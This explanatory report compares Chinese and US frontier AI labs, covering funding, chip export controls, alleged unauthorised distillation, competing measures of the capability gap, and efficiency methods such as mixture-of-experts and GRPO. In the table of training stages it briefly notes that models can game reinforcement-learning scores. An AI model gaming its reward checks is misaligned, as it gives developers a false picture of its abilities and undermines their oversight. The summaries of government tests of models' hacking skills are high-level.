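# Why Chinese AI labs stay close to the frontier, and how they compare with US developers

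## The labs, and what goes into building a model

A small number of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The best known are large language models, programs that produce text and computer code one small piece at a time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the leading American developers. Their Chinese rivals have less money and much less compute, or computing power for AI, measured by the number and quality of chips or by the arithmetic operations performed. Since October 2022 the US government has also restricted the sale of the best chips to China. Even so, in 2026 the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by well under a year on most measures.

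*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) compares the largest training runs of 2025 that have public figures. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese internet group Alibaba, took about 1.5 × 10²⁵, a thirty-third as much. Luong, an analyst at a commission that advises the US Congress on China, still judged the top American models only slightly ahead by most measures. People dispute why the gap in ability is so much smaller than the gap in compute, and hardly any of them are neutral. American labs compete with cheaper Chinese models, chip makers want to sell in China, Chinese start-ups are seeking investors, and both governments have policies to defend.

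### The Chinese labs

Most Chinese labs make their models open-weight, which means they publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. The leading American labs mostly keep their weights secret and sell access. Luong points out that most of these Chinese releases leave out the training data, so an outsider can study how the model behaves without seeing what went into it.

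The blog Interconnected, whose writer toured most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026, sorts them into independent companies and units of large technology firms. Independent companies have to find their own money and training data, while units can rely on the parent firm for both.

DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, is the most famous independent lab. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI research unit at High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. It took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised more than $7 billion (Dina, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, 2026). The main backers were the internet group Tencent and the battery maker CATL, and Liang kept control. A further round, complete by November, raised roughly 100 billion yuan (about US$15 billion). That implied a value of $86 billion for the company, of which Liang still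 held 67.4%, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). DeepSeek's general-purpose models are the V series, and V4 appeared in preview in April 2026. Its best-known reasoning model is R1, and it publishes the weights of all these models.

Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Yang Zhilin founded it in 2023 after doing AI research at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Its investors include Alibaba, Tencent, IDG Capital and HSG, formerly Sequoia Capital China, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). The Decoder's *Moonshot AI closes $500 million Series C to fund Kimi-K3 development* put the company's value at $4.3 billion around the end of 2025. By November 2026 investors had bought in at a valuation of about $50 billion, as wallstreet:online's *50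 Milliarden* reported. Between those dates Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and is the largest open-weight model in the world. Under its licence, a company that hosts K3 commercially and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot.

Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, so American suppliers need a licence to sell it controlled technology. MiniMax, whose main models are the M series (M1, M2, M2.5), raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong. Zhipu is also listed, and both companies publish their models' weights.

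Among the labs inside large firms, Alibaba's Qwen has the widest reach. Its models are the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and other developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of them there by March 2026. Alibaba publishes the weights of most Qwen models, but not those of Qwen3-Max. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, develops its models in a unit named Seed and offers them through the chatbot Doubao. In 2025 it released the weights of a mid-sized model, Seed-OSS, but kept its flagships closed. Tencent and the phone and car maker Xiaomi had also released weights from their model families, Hunyuan and MiMo, by 2025.

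The two groups are connected through ownership. Tencent has its own lab and owns part of both DeepSeek and Moonshot. Alibaba develops Qwen and owns a stake in Moonshot.

### Beside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Anthropic gives the clearest view of an American lab's finances because it had to disclose them before listing its shares in November 2026. It employed about 940 people at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) counted $141 billion raised before the listing, of which the company still had $131 billion. The listing raised another $81.3 billion, a record, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic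 jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

Chinese AI start-ups sell far less than Anthropic and OpenAI. NDTV Profit's *China AI Star Moonshot Eyes $2 Billion Annualized Sales In 2026* (2026) puts annualised revenue, roughly the current rate of sales projected over a year, at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI by the middle of 2026. In August it was $1.6 billion for Z.ai, a little over $1 billion for Moonshot and $800 million for MiniMax. Together, the three Chinese companies were selling at about a thirtieth of the rate of the two American ones. Moonshot's figure is what it told investors before a share sale, so it is unlikely to be too low. OpenAI also raised $122 billion in commitments in a single round in March 2026, according to Yellow's *Anthropic Submits Secret S-1, Eyes October IPO At Near-Trillion Valuation* (2026).

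Google is harder to classify because a much larger business funds its Gemini models, as is the case with Alibaba's and ByteDance's models. Its parent, Alphabet, is one of four American companies that together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

Anthropic estimated in its IPO prospectus that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) took this group to include rival AI labs that pay to use Anthropic's model, Claude, and train their own models on its responses.

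### How a language model is made

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are adjustable numbers that start out random. In **pre-training**, the model goes through a very large collection of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. It minimises the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The model picks up facts and grammar without being taught them explicitly, because they help it predict.

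A common rule of thumb puts the training compute of this stage at 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters used on each token and *D* is the number of tokens. Luong gives Qwen3-Max a trillion parameters and 36 trillion tokens of training data. If every parameter worked on every token, training would take about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations, some 14 times Luong's compute figure. The difference comes from a design called mixture-of-experts, in which each token passes through only a small share of the parameters, and which can greatly reduce the number of chips needed. Luong's compute figure fits about 70 billion active parameters. Outsiders often use this same rule to estimate training compute, so the calculation illustrates the point but does not prove it.

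After pre-training, the model can continue any text but does not reliably answer questions. The further training that turns it into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent is called post-training, and it has two main methods.

In **supervised fine-tuning** (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Training works as before but on far less data, so it takes little compute. Good examples are expensive, and American labs buy many of theirs. Interconnected names Scale, Surge, Mercor and Handshake, which pay software engineers and management consultants to label and evaluate data, and reports finding no similar industry in China. A stronger model is a cheaper source of examples. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and companies routinely do it with their own models, as DeepSeek did when it used R1 to train a set of smaller ones. Distillation that breaks the terms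 of the company whose model is used is unauthorised distillation, which American labs call "illicit" or an "attack".

In **reinforcement learning** (RL), the model tries a task many times and a checker scores each attempt. The checker may be a test that code must pass, the known answer to a mathematics problem, or another model that grades the attempt. The algorithm then makes the steps that led to high scores more probable. Models learned through RL to work through problems at length before answering. RL has become a larger part of training since early 2025, when OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as its last model to rely mainly on larger pre-training.

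**Inference** means running a finished model to answer users. One answer takes very little computing power, but a popular model has to produce millions, and the chips that serve customers cannot train the next model at the same time. After Moonshot released K3, demand strained its computing capacity. Open weights can ease this problem because other companies can run the model on their own chips.

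Each stage draws differently on the four things a lab needs:

| Stage | Compute | Algorithms | Data | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Thousands of chips for weeks or months | Model design, such as mixture-of-experts | Trillions of tokens from the web, books and company records | Engineers who clean data and keep a huge run going when hardware fails |
| SFT | Little | Much the same as in pre-training | Example answers of high quality | Experts who write and grade the answers |
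| RL | From modest to very large, much of it for generating attempts | Methods for scoring attempts and updating the model | Tasks with results that a program can check | Researchers who design tasks and notice when the model games the score |
| Inference | Grows with the number of users | Methods that use fewer or less precise calculations per token | None, though use can yield new data | Engineers who run the service |

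Figures for a single training run leave out the compute used in earlier experiments, including failed ones. A lab that can learn from another lab's published methods or model outputs saves some of that compute.

### From the export controls to the autumn of 2026

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences, which it would seldom grant, for sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. It has revised these export controls repeatedly since. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that was cheaper than similar American ones, and stock markets around the world fell. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models on a large scale. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported such attempts too, according to Brookings. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The testing firm Artificial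 Analysis ranked it third in the world, but newer American models had pushed it down to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. A White House official accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips and repeated the distillation charge. The company did not answer requests for comment, according to The Straits Times' *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026).

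By autumn the dispute had spread from chips to access to American models. In September Anthropic accused Moonshot of secretly sending Kimi users' requests to Claude and presenting the replies as Kimi's. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities". Beijing rejected the charge and said that many AI companies use distillation. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Korea Times that the allegations were still contested, but that Washington seemed to be discovering that the outputs of frontier models might be a form of technology transfer. Some in Washington already hoped that delaying or limiting releases of the strongest American models would set China back. Interconnected doubted that the effect would last long, because the labs inside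 large firms depend much less on distillation.

There are four main explanations for the short lag. Chinese labs, and many engineers elsewhere, credit efficient engineering, which gets more ability out of each operation. Anthropic and the US security agencies emphasise unauthorised distillation, which spares a follower much of the work of discovery. Others point to American chips, which Chinese labs get by buying them legally, by smuggling, or by renting restricted ones in data centres outside China. Still others say China has the researchers and training data to keep up, although Interconnected argues that it has no advantage in data.

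## How far behind Chinese models are, and how the gap is measured

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that the same model was at least four months behind, with a best guess of six. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* described a gap that could reach nine months. Much of the disagreement arises because these writers relied on different tests, and some because they defined the gap differently.

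### Counting in months

The backward-looking capability gap is the time since the best American model first passed the level of the current best Chinese model. The forward-looking gap is the time until a Chinese model reaches the level of the current best American model. People normally mean the backward-looking gap because the other requires a forecast, as scaling01 (2026) notes in a blog analysis of Kimi K3, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

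The backward-looking and forward-looking gaps are equal only if both sides improve at the same steady rate. Suppose US models lead by *d* points on some scale, and the US and Chinese frontiers rise by *u* and *c* points a year. The backward-looking gap, the time since US models were at the current Chinese level, is then *d*/*u* years. The forward-looking gap, the time Chinese models will take to reach the current US level, is *d*/*c* years. If Chinese models improve more slowly, the forward-looking gap is longer.

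Both versions need a single scale of ability, and no one test can supply it, because models reach the top of most benchmarks within one to three years, as Epoch AI, a research institute, points out. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) stitches many benchmarks together. It uses a method from school testing called item response theory, which gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

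Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the benchmark's difficulty (the ability at which a model scores 50%), and *a* is how steeply scores rise with ability. Epoch estimates all of these together from the available results, so a model does not need to have taken every test. The zero of the scale is arbitrary. Epoch estimates that the highest ability on the scale has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so points can be roughly converted into time.

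Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.60 in Epoch's data. The first American model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.45 and came out on 18 November 2025. That was 153 days before K2.6, a gap of five months. K2.6 only just beat OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 150.00 in August 2025, and counting from GPT-5's release instead would make the gap more than eight months.

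When K2.6 appeared on 20 April, the best American model on general release was GPT-5.4 Pro, with an ECI of 157.73. Kimi K3 followed 87 days later, and scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.53 for it from the available results, still below GPT-5.4 Pro. The forward-looking gap on 20 April was therefore probably longer than three months, though nobody could have calculated it from the scores available then.

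The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for K2.6 runs from 148.44 to 159.28, or from below GPT-5 to roughly the level of GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days after K2.6. Comparisons between two models are more certain, since much of the error affects both alike. But the scores also change when Epoch adds data. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 144.60 in one dataset to 146.46 in a later one, a difference equal to about seven weeks of progress at the frontier.

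### What the evaluators found

Epoch has the longest series of measurements. For each day since 2023, it took the best Chinese model and calculated how long ago the best American model was at the same level, counting models within one point of each other as equal. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The 14-month gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Throughout this period, every model at the frontier was American.

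A second Epoch study covers 1 January to 28 May 2026 and compares open-weight models with closed ones. This is close to comparing China with the United States, since the strongest open-weight models of those months were Chinese. The average lag was four months under a generous matching rule. Epoch recalculated its index many times on resampled benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of those runs. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The average difference in ability was 8 points, or about seven months at 14 points a year, which fits the stricter rule better.

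In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), put the lag in hacking skills at four to seven months, compared with six to ten in the institute's internal tests of models from January to September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI treats its attack simulations as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and warns against drawing conclusions about abilities other than hacking.

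The longest official estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's evaluator. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. It used a simpler form of item response theory than Epoch, without the slope *a*, and fitted it to individual questions. It gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times V4 Pro's.

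CAISI has a stake in the results. It sits in the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, and the Trump administration's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, according to NIST, its parent agency. As precautions, CAISI fixed its set of benchmarks before it saw any results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Its later findings were also more favorable to Chinese models. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, a model six months older, overall, and it matched Claude Opus 4.6 on hacking, as UK AISI had found on its short tasks.

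The most recent estimate covers GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a November analysis by Barry at Epoch, found that the model's hacking score matched that of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The analysis measured only cybersecurity, though Tom's Hardware reported the result as a gap in overall intelligence.

### Why a lead of 2.7% means little

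The 2026 AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI put the American lead at 2.7%, one of the best-known figures for the gap. It is based on votes at Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers to the same request and choose the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations do with game results. The best American model was rated 39 points above the best Chinese one, a gap equal to 2.7% of a rating of about 1,450.

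Only differences between ratings carry information. Arena could add 1,000 to every rating without changing a single prediction, and the lead would drop to 1.6%. What 39 points do imply is a rate of wins:

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

The American model would win about 56% of the votes between the two, a real but modest preference among people judging single answers. That percentage doesn't show how many months separate the models. K3's best result was a similarly modest lead. In July it topped Arena's ranking for front-end code (the visible part of websites) with 1,679 points, to 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Counterpoint Research. With a 48-point lead, K3 would win about 57% of the votes between them. NDTV noted that no Chinese model had topped Arena's coding leaderboard before.

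Percentage gaps in test scores are no easier to interpret. According to TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap on leading benchmarks at a record low of 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In the same month, Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reported that Fable 5 was about 17% ahead of GLM-5.2 on an average of benchmark tasks. A gap of a few per cent can hide a large difference in ability when scores are near the top of an easy test, but on a hard test it may take a month to close.

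### What distorts the measures

DeepSeek's own report on V4 Pro compared it with American models about two months old. CAISI arrived at eight months largely by including tests that DeepSeek had left out. Some of its results, in percentages of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | Access to the questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 96 | 91 | 90 |
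| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | Public | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | A few outside parties | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | CAISI only | 78 | 60 | 44 |

One possible explanation is that Chinese labs tune their models to the published tests. The Hindustan Times reported that Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found a similar pattern across many models, with Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. He thinks the labs may "teach to the test" without meaning to. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that the whole industry does this, since many companies buy training data aimed at the benchmarks they are behind on, but it still judges GLM-5.3 to be probably narrower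 than its American rivals. Another possible explanation is that the private tests tend to be harder. In the table, V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking puzzles, which are public, while all three models scored near the ceiling on the science questions, leaving little room for a gap. CAISI's results cannot fully separate the effect of a test being private from the effect of it being difficult.

The measured gap depends on the choice of index as much as on the choice of test. In the week K3 launched, scaling01 measured it as 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the preliminary ECI score, where it fell between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. By scaling01's count, 58% of the Artificial Analysis index was agent tasks and short coding problems, which Chinese labs do well on. Moonshot's own launch results were similarly weighted. Of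 the 35 benchmarks, 24 tested vision or agent work, and none tested hacking, biology or very long documents. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 but Fable 5 on only 12. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that Epoch runs, K3 was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

Indices also change their methods, so scores from different months may not be comparable. In April, Kimi K2.6 scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis index and the three joint leaders scored 57, according to Open Source For You's *Kimi K2.6 Pushes Open-Weights AI To Within Three Points Of Frontier Models*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that in August, on a revised version of the index, K3 and GLM-5.3 tied at 60, three points below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. By late November, Tom's Hardware reported Claude Fable 5.2 in first place with 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, on 47.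 K3.1 Pro is unlikely to be 13 points worse than its predecessor. Artificial Analysis had changed its method again by then, so November's 18-point gap is not comparable with August's three-point gap.

Tom's Hardware links part of the fall to weak factual reliability. It names AA-Omniscience, a test of how often a model makes things up, among the additions that hurt Chinese models. But Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* page lists that test among the nine already in the index in August, so adding it cannot explain the drop, though giving it more weight might. The weakness matters either way, because an index made up mostly of coding and reasoning tasks barely reflects it.

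All these comparisons leave out models that labs have not released. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to a restricted group, and its own staff had been using it since 24 February. scaling01 estimates its ECI at 161. K3 was well below that level in July, so including Mythos Preview doesn't change the backward-looking gap. It does change the forward-looking gap, because scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models reaching 161 only in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. scaling01 also thinks that American labs test for safety more thoroughly, which could hide about another month of their lead. Chinese labs sometimes hold models back too. Z.ai, for example, delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking skills.

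Release dates also add noise. The backward-looking gap grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, then drops suddenly. The gap is therefore at a low point on launch day, which is one reason the estimates from K3's first week were so small. Epoch avoids this by averaging the gap over every day in a period.

### The gap through 2025 and 2026

In Epoch's data through December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the gap was around eight months by then. That is wider than many people thought after DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025, when China seemed to have nearly drawn level. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it appeared in November, but still behind the American leaders. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December, used outside data to put open models four to eight months behind.

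The gap narrowed in the first half of 2026. K2.6 was five months behind on the ECI in April, and K3 was about as close in July, even though the frontier had advanced. K3 also beat Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking at 40% lower cost, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 compared less well in government tests of its cyber capabilities. In UK AISI and CAISI's joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in the simulated network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. On 41 tasks that involved breaking into the engine of the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading American models did so on 20 on average.

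K3 fell from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index between July and mid-September, after releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times. A model's rank depends on how many rivals have released something lately, so a low rank can go with a small gap in points. In August GLM-5.3 ranked eighth with 60 points, only three behind Opus 5. New American models also don't lengthen the backward-looking gap, which is measured from the date the frontier passed K3's level. That gap had still grown with time, and if no other Chinese model had overtaken K3 by mid-September, the ECI gap would have been six to seven months.

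The evidence that the gap widened in the autumn is weaker than the headlines suggest. Barry's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 is longer than the four months UK AISI and CAISI had estimated for GLM-5.2 on hacking, but the tests differ. The nine-month gap in Tom's Hardware was a projection of what might happen if restrictions on chips and on copying model outputs held, not a measurement. In September, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had estimated a gap of three to six months for open-weight models.

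American models have consistently led on every broad measure of ability, even when a Chinese model has come first on a single task. Most estimates based on many kinds of test put the gap at four to eight months. Indices weighted towards coding and agent work give shorter gaps, and private tests give longer ones. The narrowing in the first half of 2026 is less certain, because it depends partly on when Moonshot and Z.ai released their models.

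A gap that stays the same in months can also grow in ability. Epoch found that non-reasoning models had improved by only 6 points a year on the ECI, while the frontier has improved by 14 a year since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. A seven-month gap was about 3.5 points at the older pace and is about 8 at the newer one, so a lab that stays seven months behind has to improve more than twice as fast as it used to.

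## The case that efficient engineering explains the pace

DeepSeek and Moonshot support the efficiency explanation with technical reports that detail their designs and quantify the savings. Brookings attributes Chinese developers' focus on efficiency partly to necessity, because export controls and smaller budgets make it nearly impossible for them to compete on compute. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind argued after the launch of Kimi K3 that scarcity had forced innovation, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Somaia cited Mooncake, the in-house system that runs Moonshot's models, which the company built because it did not have enough chips.

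Efficiency gains shorten the lag only if they are larger at Chinese labs than at American ones. If a method helps both equally, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out.

### How the methods save compute

A language model is a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step combines information from earlier tokens into each token, and a feed-forward step then processes each token separately. The feed-forward steps hold most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model splits each feed-forward step into many smaller networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and the model runs only the few with the highest scores. The model can therefore store far more knowledge without a matching increase in computation per token.

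The table applies the 6 × *N* × *D* rule for training compute to three Chinese models. The figures come from DeepSeek's V3 report, *Kimi K2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Model | All parameters | Used on each token | Pre-training tokens | Estimated operations | Operations if all parameters were in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
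| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 9.3 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |

The last column exaggerates the saving, because a model that used all its parameters on every token would probably be more capable than a mixture-of-experts model of the same total size. The design also works poorly if the router keeps sending tokens to the same experts, because the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Labs usually add a penalty to the training objective to spread tokens more evenly, which can reduce quality somewhat. In V3, DeepSeek mostly avoided the penalty by raising the scores of underused experts and lowering those of overused ones after each training step.

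The second big demand on hardware is memory. To produce a new token, the attention step uses every earlier token, so the model stores a key (the numbers it matches against) and a value (the information it passes on) for each of them in the KV cache. V3 has 128 attention units, or heads, working in parallel in each layer. If each head stored a key and a value of 128 numbers, one token would take up 128 × 128 × 2 = 32,768 numbers per layer. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) stores one compressed list of 512 numbers, plus 64 that record position, and rebuilds the keys and values from that list. The total is 576 numbers, about a 57th as many. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens at 16 bits per number, the cache for V3's 61 layers takes about 7 gigabytes with MLA and 400 gigabytes without it.

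Few labs would have used the 400-gigabyte version, though. A common alternative lets groups of heads share keys and values. With eight groups and the same head size, it stores 2,048 numbers per token and layer, about 3.6 times as many as MLA.

DeepSeek also trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, when 16 bits were the norm. Numbers half as long take half the memory, and V3's chips multiply them about twice as fast. Rounding errors can pile up over millions of steps, so DeepSeek kept higher precision for running sums and for the master copy of the weights. In smaller test runs, the training error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run. Labs have since started using four bits for finished models, applying the rounding during training so that the model learns to tolerate it. Alibaba's techniques of this kind can halve the memory a model needs without hurting its performance, according to Brookings.

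MLA shrinks the cache, but the model still compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. A text of a million tokens takes about 500 billion comparisons in every layer. Sparse attention cuts most of them. In DeepSeek-V3.2, from late 2025, a small scoring network that needs little compute rates the earlier tokens, and the full attention step uses only a fixed number of the highest-rated ones. DeepSeek more than halved its prices when it introduced the method. Sparse attention saves the most computation on long texts, such as the working record of an agent that has been running for hours.

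Muon saves compute in pre-training itself. The standard optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters after each batch) is AdamW, which sets the step for each parameter separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, treats a whole matrix of parameters as one object. The raw update to a matrix usually pushes hard in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest, so the model is slow to learn whatever lies in the weak directions. Any update can be written as

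*M* = *U* Σ *V*ᵀ

where *U* and *V* hold the directions and Σ holds the strength of each. Muon replaces *M* with *U V*ᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength. An exact calculation would be slow, so labs approximate it with repeated matrix multiplications. DeepSeek uses ten rounds for V4, eight to get close quickly and two to settle the strengths at 1.

Moonshot reported in 2025 that the Muon optimizer needed about half the compute of AdamW to reach the same result. Training with Muon tended to become unstable at large scale because some attention scores grew too large. Moonshot added a step to cap these scores for Kimi K2, and reports that it trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, a sudden jump in errors that can force engineers to repeat part of a run.

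### How DeepSeek trained R1

The last of the well-known savings is in reinforcement learning. In the usual method a lab trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict what score an attempt will get. The algorithm compares the real score with the prediction to decide whether the attempt was better than expected. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), does without the second network. The model attempts each question several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the others:

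advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model tries a mathematics problem four times and solves it once, so its scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The algorithm makes the tokens of the correct attempt more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, and it limits how much one update can change the model. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The lab therefore needs problems that the model can solve some of the time.

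DeepSeek first applied GRPO to V3 without any example answers, scoring its outputs with automatic checks of the result and format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to over 70% on the AIME, a difficult US mathematics contest for school students. Its reasoning, however, was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek began with supervised fine-tuning on a small set of readable examples and then ran RL. It turned the best attempts into new examples for another round of fine-tuning, and finished with RL that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, DeepSeek reported that all this work cost $294,000, in addition to the cost of V3.

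### The $5.6 million run and Amodei's reply

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The run took 2.788 million GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour), or about 57 days. Pre-training used 2.664 million of those hours, extending the model to longer texts took 119,000 and post-training 5,000. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per GPU-hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) described the result as a GPT-4-level model for just $5.6 million, and the figure became the best-known evidence for Chinese efficiency. Several costs are missing from it:

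- Earlier experiments on designs, algorithms and data, which DeepSeek's report explicitly excludes.
- The chips themselves. The $2 is a notional rent, and DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, worth around $1 billion. The V3 run occupied about 4% of them.
- Salaries, and the collection and cleaning of the data.
- R1's reinforcement learning, and the cost of serving users.

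Dario Amodei, chief executive of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, replied in January 2025 with *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote the essay to defend stricter export controls, but he accepted the $5.6 million figure for V3 at face value and called DeepSeek's work on the KV cache and mixture-of-experts innovative. He objected to people comparing V3's cost with billions of dollars. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, he wrote, had cost a few tens of millions, and Anthropic had trained it nine to 12 months before V3.

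Amodei then estimated what a model like V3 should have cost. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's GPT-4o should by then have cost a third to a quarter as much to train. V3 was worse than those models, which he thought accounted for another factor of two. Together these make a factor of about eight, so he considered a model that cost an eighth as much as the American ones "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve".

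V3 beat the trend only if Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost more than about $45 million, eight times V3's $5.6 million. Amodei, who would not give Sonnet's exact cost, said that V3 was on the trend at best. The argument depends heavily on the fourfold annual rate. His own team's published estimate from 2020 was 1.68-fold a year, though it left out better hardware. At that rate, if Sonnet cost $45 million, the trend would have predicted about $13 million for V3, and DeepSeek would have spent less than half that.

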